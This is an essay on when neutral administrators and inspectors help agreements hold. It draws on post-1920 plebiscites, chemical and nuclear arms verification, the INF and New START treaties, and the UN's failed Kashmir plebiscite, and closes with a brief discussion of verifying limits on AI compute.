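# Preconditions for neutral administration and verification in arms control agreements

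## Neutral administrators, plebiscites and weapons inspections

A neutral administrator is a person or body outside a dispute that runs a vote, a territory or an inspection system on behalf of the parties. States have mostly used neutral administrators for plebiscites and weapons inspections. When two states claim the same territory, an outside commission may hold a plebiscite, in which the people of the territory vote on which state it should belong to or whether it should be independent. When states agree to limit or destroy weapons, outside inspectors may handle verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping the agreement. If one party did this work alone, the other would have little reason to believe the result.

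Much of the experience with plebiscites comes from the settlement after the First World War. *Plebiscites Held Since 1920 Under the Control or Supervision of International Organizations* (1957), a memorandum by the UN Secretariat, covers nine votes. The smallest was in the town of Sopron and its villages, an area of about 48,000 people between Austria and Hungary. The largest was in Upper Silesia, an industrial region of about 2,280,000 people that both Germany and Poland wanted. All nine rested on an agreement between states or a decision of an international body, unlike votes that one state stages to justify an annexation, such as Germany's in Austria in 1938.

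### What a plebiscite administrator does

Running a plebiscite starts with the roll, the list of people who may vote. In Schleswig, where the inhabitants chose between Germany and Denmark in 1920, local boards with equal numbers of Germans and Danes drew up a provisional list. Anyone then had six days to object to an inclusion or omission. A control commission ruled on the objections within seven days, and the whole procedure took seventeen days. Deciding who qualifies as an inhabitant can matter as much as counting the votes. The Treaty of Versailles gave the vote to people born in the area even if they had moved away long before, and the commissions found it hard to check claims from outside the area.

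The Schleswig commission forbade officials to influence voters, kept non-residents out of the campaign, barred people under twenty from public meetings, censored printed propaganda and regulated the sale of alcohol. It also had to keep the peace. German troops and officials left the area before the vote, and Allied troops moved in.

In most of the European votes, voters received one ballot for each state, sealed their choice in an envelope in private, and put the envelope in the ballot box. In some later votes, they also had to tear the rejected ballot and put it in the envelope, presumably so that nobody could demand to see it afterwards. Much of the remaining work of running a plebiscite is paperwork. For example, the annexes to the United Nations report on the 1956 plebiscite in British Togoland, in West Africa, include forms for appointing polling assistants, listing tendered votes and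 accounting for ballot papers.

Finally, in the fuller mandates, the administrator certifies the result, which means declaring the process sound enough to rely on. The most thorough case in *Enhancing the effectiveness of the principle of periodic and genuine elections* (1991), a report by the UN Secretary-General, is Namibia in 1989. Namibians were electing a constituent assembly rather than voting in a plebiscite, but the tasks were the same. South Africa, which controlled the territory, ran the election. A UN Special Representative, Martti Ahtisaari, had to satisfy himself that each measure was fair before it took effect, and he had a mission of almost 8,000 people to help him. At the end he certified the election as free and fair.

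"Administrator" covers a range of roles. The commissions of 1920 mostly governed the territory as well as holding the vote. In Namibia, somebody else ran the election, but the UN supervised it and had something close to a veto at each stage. In Togoland, Britain organised the plebiscite, and a UN commissioner with a staff of observers watched and advised.

### What an arms inspectorate does

An inspectorate usually starts from a baseline declaration, in which each party states what it holds. Inspectors check later changes against this declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, with a general plan for destroying both. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's body in The Hague, then check these declarations on site.

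Inspectors have wide rights on site, with some odd-looking limits. They have unimpeded access and choose what to examine. They may read records and interview staff with the state's representatives present, but they may not operate anything. The state's or the facility's representatives take any photographs the inspectors request, and normally draw the chemical samples too, while the inspectors watch. At least two approved laboratories analyse any sample that leaves the site, and the state may keep a portion.

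The inspectors report on a fixed timetable and never rule on guilt. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team gives the state its preliminary findings in writing. Within ten days it writes a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the state's comments go into an annex. If doubts remain, the OPCW's Director-General asks the state to explain. If the explanation doesn't resolve them, or if the facts suggest a breach, the matter goes to the Executive Council, a body of member states.

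The OPCW is an institutional inspectorate, meaning that its inspectors work for an international body, either created by the agreement or already in existence. In the older pattern, party-on-party inspection, the states bound by an agreement inspect each other without a neutral body. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

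A challenge inspection is one that a party requests, usually at short notice, because it suspects a breach. National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismic stations, which need no access to the other side's territory.

### The commitment problem

Inspectors and commissions address one obstacle to agreement, which is that each side can hide what it has. Another obstacle would remain even if neither side hid anything: the side that gives something up first may be unable to get it back if the other side then stops complying. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

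James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each also prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeating the game does not help, because a man who trusts wrongly is dead and cannot retaliate. Fearon assumes that both men know each other's motives perfectly, so the problem comes entirely from their situation and not from any misunderstanding.

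His example from real diplomacy is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The islands were worth little in themselves, but the Finns refused, in large part because they expected Stalin to use them as leverage to demand more. The Winter War followed.

Information alone therefore does not solve a commitment problem. An inspector's report of a breach helps the injured side if it arrives while that side can still halt its own withdrawal or rebuild what it gave up, but it is of little use to a government that scrapped its last launcher the week before.

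In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Barbara Walter (1997) applies the argument to civil wars, where it is strongest. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. Walter argues that this is because a civil war settlement requires both sides to disband their armies, after which neither can enforce the deal or survive an attack. She reports that negotiations always succeeded where an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, but this finding rests on few cases, since only seventeen of her forty-one wars reached formal peace talks.

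Her guarantor, however, differs from a neutral administrator. It needs a self-interest in upholding the deal, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. Syria, one of her examples, was hardly neutral in Lebanon. A plebiscite commission backed by Allied soldiers meets these requirements in part, but the OPCW, with about a hundred inspectors, falls far short of them.

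This carries over to arms control less than the gunslinger example suggests because, as Walter notes, states that make a deal keep their armies. They can build early-warning systems and hold back forces, so a state that has been cheated may be no worse off than before it signed. The danger lies in steps that cannot be made small. In Fearon's analysis of territory, war occurs only if even the smallest possible transfer would shift the military odds sharply. Walter likewise locates the problem at a threshold beyond which a side can no longer defend itself alone, and she doubts that gradual disarmament helps if it must eventually cross that threshold. Robert Powell (2006) warns that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label. The term explains something only when one can say what is given up and why it cannot be recovered.

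### Three conditions, as questions

Anyone drafting an agreement that leans on an outsider has to answer three questions:

- What does each side withdraw?
- Who administers, and with what powers?
- In what order do the steps come?

An agreement to withdraw forces, weapons or other assets has to specify their kind and number, and the place and date of their removal. If it leaves any of these open, each side will judge for itself whether the other has complied.

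An administrator's powers matter at least as much as who the administrator is. A commission that can dismiss a police chief has far more power than one that can only write to the government about him.

Sequencing is the order in which the parties carry out their obligations, together with the event that triggers each step. It determines who is exposed and for how long, which matters because of the commitment problem.

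The UN plan for Namibia addressed all three. South African forces and the fighters of SWAPO, the independence movement, were to stop shooting and stay in their bases, and local military and paramilitary forces were to disband. Before the election campaign could start, the authorities had to release political prisoners and the Special Representative had to be satisfied with the electoral procedures. The plan allowed seven months for all of this. In Kashmir, where UN resolutions from 1948 onwards called for a plebiscite, the withdrawals required before the vote were never completed.

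These questions help sort cases, but they may not be complete. Even an agreement with good answers to all of them could collapse because one government stopped wanting it.

### Where a vote and an inspection are alike, and where they are not

Plebiscites and weapons inspections already share some vocabulary. The Secretary-General's 1991 report uses "verification" for the supervision and observation of votes. Writers on AI agreements have based their arguments on arms control and appear not to have tested the comparison with plebiscites, so it matters how similar the two practices are.

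Plebiscites and weapons inspections both exist because the parties dispute a fact, such as what the inhabitants want or what is inside a building, and each has a motive to misstate it. One party also usually controls the territory or site in question. At Sopron in 1921, the Allied generals in charge did not set up a system to supervise the Hungarian officials, and Allied troops took over the area only two days before the vote. Austria lost and protested that Hungarians alone had prepared the voter registers. A chemical weapons inspector is in a similar position when the host's staff take the sample, so the rules have the inspector watch and a second laboratory check the sample.

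The losing side must then accept the finding. Austria accepted the Sopron result within about two months, after the Allied powers had upheld it. In Upper Silesia, Germany won 59.6 percent of the vote, but the vote did not fix the frontier. The commission had to recommend a line, and its members disagreed about where it should run. When word got out that most of them favoured giving Poland only a small part of the industrial area, a Polish insurrection broke out, and the commission needed two months to regain full control. The count had gone smoothly, but the step from the count to a decision failed. Weapons inspections have the same gap between the inspectorate's factual report and what the member states do about it.

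The differences between plebiscites and weapons inspections are just as large as the similarities. A plebiscite happens once. The Saar, a coal basin governed by the League of Nations, voted for union with Germany on 13 January 1935, and the League handed it over on 1 March, after which the administrators could no longer correct any mistakes they had made. Weapons inspectors return, so they may later find something they missed, but the parties have to tolerate them for decades.

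A vote also creates the result it reports. No true result exists before polling day for a second observer to check against, so confidence in the outcome depends almost wholly on the procedure: the roll, the secrecy of the ballot and the absence of threats. A weapons inspector reports on something that already exists, and a satellite photograph or a defector may later contradict the report. A suspect administrator therefore probably does more damage to a plebiscite than to an inspection, because there is very little other evidence to support the plebiscite's result.

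### Limits on AI compute

Proposals to put artificial intelligence under international agreements tend to start from compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hardware as nested, with chips on circuit boards, boards in servers, servers in clusters, and clusters in data centres, which inspectors could in principle visit. An agreement might require states to declare, monitor or ban training runs above a threshold of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). The amount of computation serves as a proxy for danger. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rules would ideally ban dangerous development directly, but people understand the dangers too poorly to write such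 a ban. States might want the limits checked because a state that holds back while a rival trains in secret may not be able to catch up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that builds on Fearon, even argues that such rivalry brings a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, hold that the political chances of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying, and they think checks on data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. The findings of such checks would be harder to interpret than a chemical sample, because the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, has no civilian use.

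## Deciding whether a neutral body is needed

Many arms control agreements have had no neutral inspector, and some have had no inspectors at all. A neutral body is one more organisation that both sides must learn to trust, so negotiators need a reason to bring one in. That reason depends on how many states sign, what inspectors would see besides the weapons they came to check, and how badly a breach would hurt the other side.

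### Four ways to check an agreement

The least intrusive option is to rely on national technical means and other intelligence. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the example of the Washington and London Naval Treaties, which limited large warships between the world wars without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one before long. Satellites later let states monitor more from outside. Talks on freezing American and Soviet missile numbers failed in 1964, but by 1972 each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, and similar talks produced the SALT I agreements.

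A treaty can make satellite monitoring easier by forbidding interference with it. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, barred Russia from draping nets over its mobile missiles to hide them from satellites (Gottemoeller 2020, *The New START Verification Regime*). But satellites cannot see inside buildings, and few states own good ones.

In party-on-party inspection, each side sends its own specialists to inspect the other's sites and believes their reports. Each side must also let a rival's officers walk around its own bases. The arrangement scales badly because each pair of states would need inspections in both directions, and the number of pairs rises from one with two states to 190 with twenty.

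A body created by the treaty, such as the OPCW, replaces all those pairs with a single staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, such a body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But the members have to build it from nothing and then retain good staff. The OPCW limits its inspectors' service to seven years, which forces experienced inspectors to leave.

The parties can instead use an existing body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. They would then have trained inspectors from the first day, but they would also take on the body's member states and those states' existing disputes, which may be unrelated to the new agreement.

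### What past treaties chose

At a two-day research sprint in April 2026, several teams analysed the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted 99 verification mechanisms from agreements made between 1959 and 2015 according to who does the verifying and whether the agreement has two parties or more than two.

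Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 are party-on-party. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53 percent are party-on-party, 26 percent belong to a body that the treaty created, and 21 percent belong to a borrowed one. Institutional inspectorates therefore run about 47 percent of the multilateral mechanisms, compared with 5 percent of the bilateral ones.

They also account for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they run only 21 percent of all mechanisms. A plausible reason is that a state that sends its own inspectors to investigate a rival it has accused will convince nobody else. The 13 seem to be treaty provisions, not completed inspections, and a right to inspect is of little use if the rules make it hard to invoke.

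Institutional inspectors tend to have access to whole areas, while party-on-party inspectors tend to examine particular items more closely. Using the same database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the party-on-party rate. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and all seven prohibitions on concealment are in bilateral treaties.

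Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 for the same 99 mechanisms, and neither team explains the difference. The agreements average about three mechanisms each, so a few treaties with many mechanisms can dominate the percentages. Many of the bilateral mechanisms probably come from agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the 95 percent figure may reflect how those two states worked more than how bilateral agreements work in general.

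The bigger limitation is that the data cover how negotiators designed treaties but not which designs worked. A mechanism that detected violations for thirty years counts the same as one that never operated. A negotiator can usefully learn from the data which designs are common, but not which one to choose.

The 99 mechanisms also leave out the treaties that nobody verifies. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues looked at 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent have no oversight. By their count, states made seventeen new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They define verification as checking by an independent body, but their examples include SALT and the INF Treaty, which had no inspections by an independent body.

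### What inspectors see besides the weapons

States almost never open every site to inspectors, although doing so could settle most worries about cheating. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns the base's layout, what else it holds and how well it is guarded, and this information can help the other side in a war.

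Their model has two states. B may secretly arm, and A watches. In each period B's effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which rises when B admits inspectors. B has no reason to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. A can use this value to reward B for complying. G is what B gains from having the new weapons, compared with what it would get if A caught and punished it. The cost of arming is k, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. The left side is what B risks by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

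This can be demanding. In an invented example that leaves out δ, S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1. If B has a one in ten chance of success in each period, A must detect at least a third of the failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles, A must detect almost nine in ten of them.

The inequality sets a minimum level of openness, and B's security sets a maximum. Above the maximum, inspections would reveal so much that A would do better to attack or out-arm B than to keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could open up until A was sure to notice any cheating.

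Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of verification requiring more access than a state could safely allow. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To prove that it had stopped, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office to them. That office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

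The evidence for Saddam's motive is fairly good. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without the trade-off, full inspections would have averted the 2003 war, but this is much harder to test.

A neutral inspector could see everything and report only whether a state has kept the agreement. The state's rival would then be more likely to detect a breach, without learning anything it could use in a war. Coe and Vaynman accept this in principle, but they see two ways for it to fail. A state may suspect that the inspector is partial and would keep quiet about cheating by the other side, or that its rival's spies have infiltrated the inspectors.

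Iraq had a neutral inspectorate, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). American intelligence reportedly penetrated its teams and used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, so UNSCOM's neutrality was worth little to Saddam.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suggests that states adjust for this. It required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives, an essential step in building a bomb. The inspectors were international, but Coe and Vaynman think easy access to the bases might still have given the United States targeting information.

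A neutral body may also be no help when a state wants to hide the size of its stocks. Britain opposed inspections between the wars partly because they would have exposed how small its stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. A neutral body that reported only that Britain was within the limit might have kept the secret, but if the agreement had begun with a baseline declaration, that would have revealed it before any inspection.

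### Mediators and guarantors

A neutral body that can keep secrets may be useful even if it has no power to enforce its decisions. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows this in a model of two players who dispute a prize. Each player knows whether it is strong or weak, but not which the other is. War destroys part of the prize, but a strong player would still rather fight a weak one than accept half.

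Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize and 60 percent of players are strong. A strong player that fights wins nine-tenths of what is left against a weak player and half of it against another strong one. It therefore expects about 53 percent of the original prize from fighting, so it turns down an offer of half.

The mediator improves on this by meeting each player privately, asking how strong it is, and then making a proposal in front of both. Any proposal to two equals gives each half. If one player is strong and the other weak, the mediator sometimes offers the strong one more than half and sometimes an equal split. A strong player offered half therefore cannot tell whether its opponent is an equal or weaker. In the example, it will accept if the offer leads it to put the chance of facing an equal at about 69 percent, because fighting is then also worth exactly half.

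Weak players would all claim to be strong if the claim carried no risk. So when both players claim to be strong, the mediator sometimes has to end the mediation, and the players then fight. Hörner and colleagues prove that the best mediator of this kind prevents war as often as an arbitrator who could impose a settlement.

Walter reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about civil wars: peace talks usually failed unless an outside power agreed to enforce the terms. Her book *Committing to Peace*, which covers every civil war fought between 1940 and 1992, again finds that such wars rarely end in a settlement without active intervention by a third party. She argues that guarantees are necessary but does not claim that they are sufficient. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary.

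The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Walter addresses the commitment problem, which arises after the signing and does not depend on what either side knows. In Hörner and colleagues' model, neither player can seize the other's share once both accept a division, and the only obstacle to peace is that each is unsure how strong the other is.

Their mediator must also be unbiased and keep what it hears to itself, and both players must believe that it will quit when it says it will. They concede that if it cannot bind itself to quit, mediation may do no better than direct talks. They also note that earlier models found no advantage in private mediation when players hide what a war would cost them, as opposed to how likely they are to win it. The theorem also assumes the best mediator anyone could design and players who calculate odds exactly, whereas a real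 government might draw the wrong conclusion from an offer of half, or from no offer.

How much an inspectorate can help in arms control therefore depends on what the hesitant side fears. An inspectorate has no troops, so it is closer to Hörner and colleagues' mediator than to Walter's guarantor. It can help a government that is unsure what weapons its rival has, but it can do much less for one that would be defenceless after a breach, because that government needs an ally or a smaller first step.

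### The INF Treaty's resident inspectors

The INF Treaty had no neutral body. It placed American inspectors at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and the inspectors could be stationed there a month later. The Soviet Union had assembled the banned missiles at Votkinsk, and the Magna plant had produced rocket motors, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

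The negotiators first had to deal with the trade-off between transparency and security. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American plants.

When talks resumed in 1985, the American side worked out a narrower plan that gave inspectors access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. At Votkinsk, the inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. The sensor gave each government much of what a discreet neutral body would have offered, without requiring either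 to trust a third party.

Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about the risk. They decided, according to Coe and Vaynman, that their military was resisting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues more generally that domestic political change can make arms control possible, and that states that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

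Disputes about the inspections went to the Special Verification Commission, a bilateral body that began meeting in Geneva in June 1988. According to FAS, monitoring at the two plants was among its main topics for the first eighteen months. Each side kept an original of every inspection report. Each also had its own people living beside the other's plant, so either could respond in kind if its people were treated badly. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, with the other side's inspectors watching.

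The inspections worked as the negotiators had designed them to, but they did not protect the treaty permanently. Resident monitoring under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, though American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons. The Russian violation that emerged in 2011 involved a cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia did not produce at Votkinsk. Gottemoeller points out that the United States discovered the breach by monitoring flight tests with national technical means and that inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would have missed it, which would have been just as true of neutral inspectors.

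The United States complained about Russian compliance from at least 2013 and left the treaty in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. A neutral finding might have made the American case more convincing to other governments, but a party to a two-state treaty can act on its own judgment that the other has broken it. Neutral findings are more useful in a treaty with many members, because the injured party has to persuade the others.

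### After New START

New START also relied on party-on-party inspection, and its inspectors had a harder task than the ones at Votkinsk. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning how the warheads worked. The inspecting side picked a missile at random. The host opened the missile's front end and put a soft cover over the objects inside, and the inspectors counted the shapes. If they counted more shapes than declared warheads, they used a radiation detector to confirm that the extra objects, such as decoys, were not nuclear.

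These ingenious procedures could not survive the collapse of relations between the two governments. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also halted the data exchanges the treaty required, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports, though both sides said they were keeping to the limits.

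It is unclear whether a neutral inspectorate would have lasted longer. Putin objected to American inspectors in particular, so a neutral team would have met his objection in principle, but he could still have refused to admit one and cited UNSCOM as the reason.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which declined to take part. Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, reports that the White House knew of no agreement to keep to the old terms and that Russia no longer considered itself bound on warhead numbers.

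On the day of expiry, the two governments did agree to restore a high-level military dialogue, which had lapsed in 2021. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

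The two sides now monitor each other's arsenals mainly by national technical means. Satellites, radars and aircraft can still count silos, submarines and bombers, and follow missile tests. They cannot count the warheads inside the front end of a missile, so each side's estimate of the other's deployed warheads will probably get less accurate every year. New START's promise not to interfere with these means presumably lapsed with the treaty, in which case Russia can now put nets over its mobile missiles without breaking the agreement.

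## Agreeing what each side withdraws

An outside body can supervise a withdrawal only if the parties have agreed who will leave. India and Pakistan accepted a UN commission, a plebiscite in Kashmir and an American admiral to run it, but they never agreed how many soldiers could stay until the vote. They argued for years over a few short phrases, and the UN documents record the argument in detail.

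### From war to ceasefire

When British rule in India ended in 1947, the Maharaja of Jammu and Kashmir had to choose between India and Pakistan. People in the west of his territory revolted against him, and tribesmen from the north-west raided it with some help from Pakistan. He asked India for military aid and acceded to India, and Indian troops moved in. Pakistan's army later entered from the west, and Pakistan was slow to report this to the United Nations. Pakistan also raised and armed local units, known as the Azad ("free") Kashmir forces, and put them under its own high command. *A Summary Review of the Mediatory Reports of the United Nations* (Graham, 1967) puts these units at 28,000 to 30,000 men. Frank Graham was the last of the three main mediators in the dispute, so his review is partly a defence of his own work.

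In 1948 the Security Council sent out a commission with members from Argentina, Belgium, Colombia, Czechoslovakia and the United States. On 13 August it proposed a settlement in stages, which appears with the later texts in the United Nations' *United Nation's Resolutions on Jammu & Kashmir*:

1. Both armies cease fire and do nothing to increase their strength in the state.
2. Pakistan withdraws its troops and uses its best endeavours to get the tribesmen and other Pakistani fighters out. "Local authorities" run the vacated territory under the commission's surveillance.
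3. The commission notifies India that the tribesmen and other fighters have left and that Pakistan's troops are leaving. India then begins to withdraw "the bulk" of its forces, in stages that it agrees with the commission. It keeps the minimum needed to help the local authorities maintain law and order.
4. The two governments consult the commission on fair conditions for letting the people decide the state's future.

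India accepted within a week. Pakistan held out until December because it found the last step too imprecise. The commission then drafted a supplement and, once both governments had accepted it, adopted it on 5 January 1949. Under this second resolution, a plebiscite would decide between India and Pakistan once the commission found that the ceasefire and the withdrawals had been carried out. The UN Secretary-General would nominate a Plebiscite Administrator, and the government of Jammu and Kashmir would formally appoint him.

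The resolution also provided for a second round of troop reductions. The commission and the administrator would decide the "final disposal" of the Indian and State forces in consultation with India. For the forces in the vacated territory, they would consult the local authorities there rather than Pakistan.

The fighting stopped on 1 January 1949, and in July the two sides agreed on a ceasefire line. They also agreed on Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz as administrator. But they could not agree on the truce terms that were supposed to set a timetable for the second and third steps, so Nimitz never took office.

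### What the wording left open

The term "bulk" did not specify a number of soldiers. Under the August resolution, only India and the commission had to agree on one, and Pakistan had no say. The commission also refused to show Pakistan the Indian withdrawal schedule in advance. Pakistan was therefore supposed to start withdrawing without knowing how many Indian soldiers would follow, or when.

The limit on the force India could keep was just as vague. Deterring an invasion takes a larger force than helping local officials keep order. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, told the commission in August 1948 that Indian troops must always be strong enough to stop outside aggression as well as internal disorder. The commission assured India that "law and order" included defence. The assurance may have been necessary to get India's acceptance, but it removed whatever limit the phrase had set.

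The August resolution did not name the Azad forces. According to Graham, the commission promised India that it would disband and disarm them on a large scale, and promised Pakistan that this would not happen until the truce agreement was complete. The two promises were compatible, but each government focused on the one that mattered to it.

Even the word "disband" was open to dispute. The United Nations Commission for India and Pakistan's *Second Interim Report* (1949) records talks in New Delhi in December 1948 between Nehru and Alfredo Lozano, the commission's Colombian member. Lozano said that the commission had meant disbanding and had assumed that disarming would follow. Nehru replied that the two were different, because thousands of men who had left their units but kept their rifles would still make refugees with other political views too afraid to come home and vote. Lozano then accepted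 "large-scale disarming" as the correct reading.

The phrase "local authorities" raised the question of who governed the area that Pakistan held. India refused to recognise the Azad Kashmir government, which claimed to govern much of that area, and the commission promised that the resolution would not imply recognition. It also told Pakistan that it had not ignored the Azad movement. Nehru argued that there could be no local authorities to consult until the Pakistani troops, the tribesmen and the other fighters had gone, which would have meant
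 completing the withdrawal before the commission knew who would run the territory. India also wanted to discuss garrisons for the Northern Areas, a thinly populated mountain region, but the commission postponed the question until the resolution was being implemented.

The texts did not fix when the administrator would take office. Lozano and a representative of the Secretary-General thought an early appointment would have a good psychological effect. Nehru called an appointment before the withdrawals premature and saw nothing useful for an administrator to do until then. In Karachi, Lozano confirmed to Pakistan that the UN would select the administrator as soon as possible after both sides had accepted the proposals, but the power to formally appoint him lay with a government on India's side of the dispute.

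Lozano also described the administrator's powers differently in the two capitals. In New Delhi he said the administrator would not take over the state's normal administration or policing. In Karachi he agreed the administrator could exercise whatever powers he considered necessary for a fair vote. Such ambiguity helps a mediator get both sides to sign, but in Kashmir it postponed the bargaining to a stage when each government could accuse the other of going back on its word.

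### McNaughton and Dixon

In December 1949 the Security Council asked its president, the Canadian general Andrew McNaughton, to try to break the deadlock. He proposed reducing forces on both sides of the ceasefire line in stages, so that people on neither side would have cause for fear at any point. Pakistan's regular troops would leave, as would the Indian regulars not needed for security or local order. The State's army and militia on India's side and the Azad forces on the other would be reduced by disbanding and disarming. The existing local authorities would keep running the Northern Areas under UN supervision. A UN representative would oversee the programme and interpret the agreement where the parties read it differently.

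McNaughton therefore clarified several phrases that the commission had left vague, though he still gave no troop numbers. Pakistan eventually accepted his plan. India rejected it as contrary to the two resolutions and to the assurances it had received. The plan treated the State's army, which India regarded as lawful, much like the units that Pakistan had raised to fight it. In March 1950 the Council nevertheless called for demilitarisation within five months, based on McNaughton's principles, with India abstaining. It also replaced the commission with a single UN representative.

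The first representative was Sir Owen Dixon, an Australian judge. To make the vote safe, he proposed that either a coalition with a coalition armed force or a neutral administration with a neutral force govern Kashmir during the vote. India rejected both options, arguing that they departed from the resolutions and condoned Pakistan's aggression.

Dixon then suggested a conference to discuss holding a plebiscite only in the Vale of Kashmir and its surroundings, and dividing the rest of the state between India and Pakistan. He set conditions that he thought necessary for a fair vote. Pakistan accepted the conference on those conditions, but India refused them. He resigned, reporting that the parties disagreed on how far to demilitarise, what procedure to follow, and how much control over the state's government a fair plebiscite required.

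### Graham's twelve proposals

At the insistence of both governments, the Council gave Graham a narrower mandate in March 1951, requiring him to work within the two resolutions. It also asked the parties to let an arbitrator, appointed by the President of the International Court of Justice, decide anything they could not settle. India would not accept arbitration, and Graham left it out of his plans, along with coalition governments and UN troops.

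His main idea was to merge the two rounds of withdrawals into "a single, continuous process". Under the original order, Pakistan had to remove all of its troops, and India most of its own, before anyone decided what would happen to the remaining forces. If both rounds happened together, each side would know from the start what it would face at the end.

Each government favored the part of this proposal that brought forward the other's concessions. India was willing to combine the first round with the disbanding of the Azad forces, but not with most of the later reductions in its own and the State's forces. Pakistan was willing to disband Azad units early if India also withdrew the troops left after the "bulk" had gone, and reduced the State's army and militia.

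Graham put this idea into twelve proposals in September 1951. By December the governments had agreed on eight, including promises not to go to war over Kashmir and to observe the ceasefire. The *Third Report of Mr. Frank P. Graham, United Nations Representative* (1952) records that Pakistan then accepted the other four with some qualifications. India replied that it could easily settle the dates for completing the withdrawals and appointing the administrator if the two sides first agreed on the number and kind of forces that would stay.

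Graham had at first suggested a formula under which each side would keep the lowest possible number of troops, in proportion to what it had on 1 January 1949. Pakistan estimated that there had been about 68,000 combatants on its side of the line and 84,000 on India's, a ratio of roughly four to five. But at most 30,000 of those 68,000 were Azad troops. The rest were presumably Pakistani regulars and other fighters from outside the state, all of whom had to leave under the August resolution. The formula would still have counted them in setting the size of the force that remained.

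India instead wanted to keep 21,000 regular troops and 6,000 State militia. Pakistan's side would have a civil armed force of 4,000 local residents, and only half of them could be Azad supporters.

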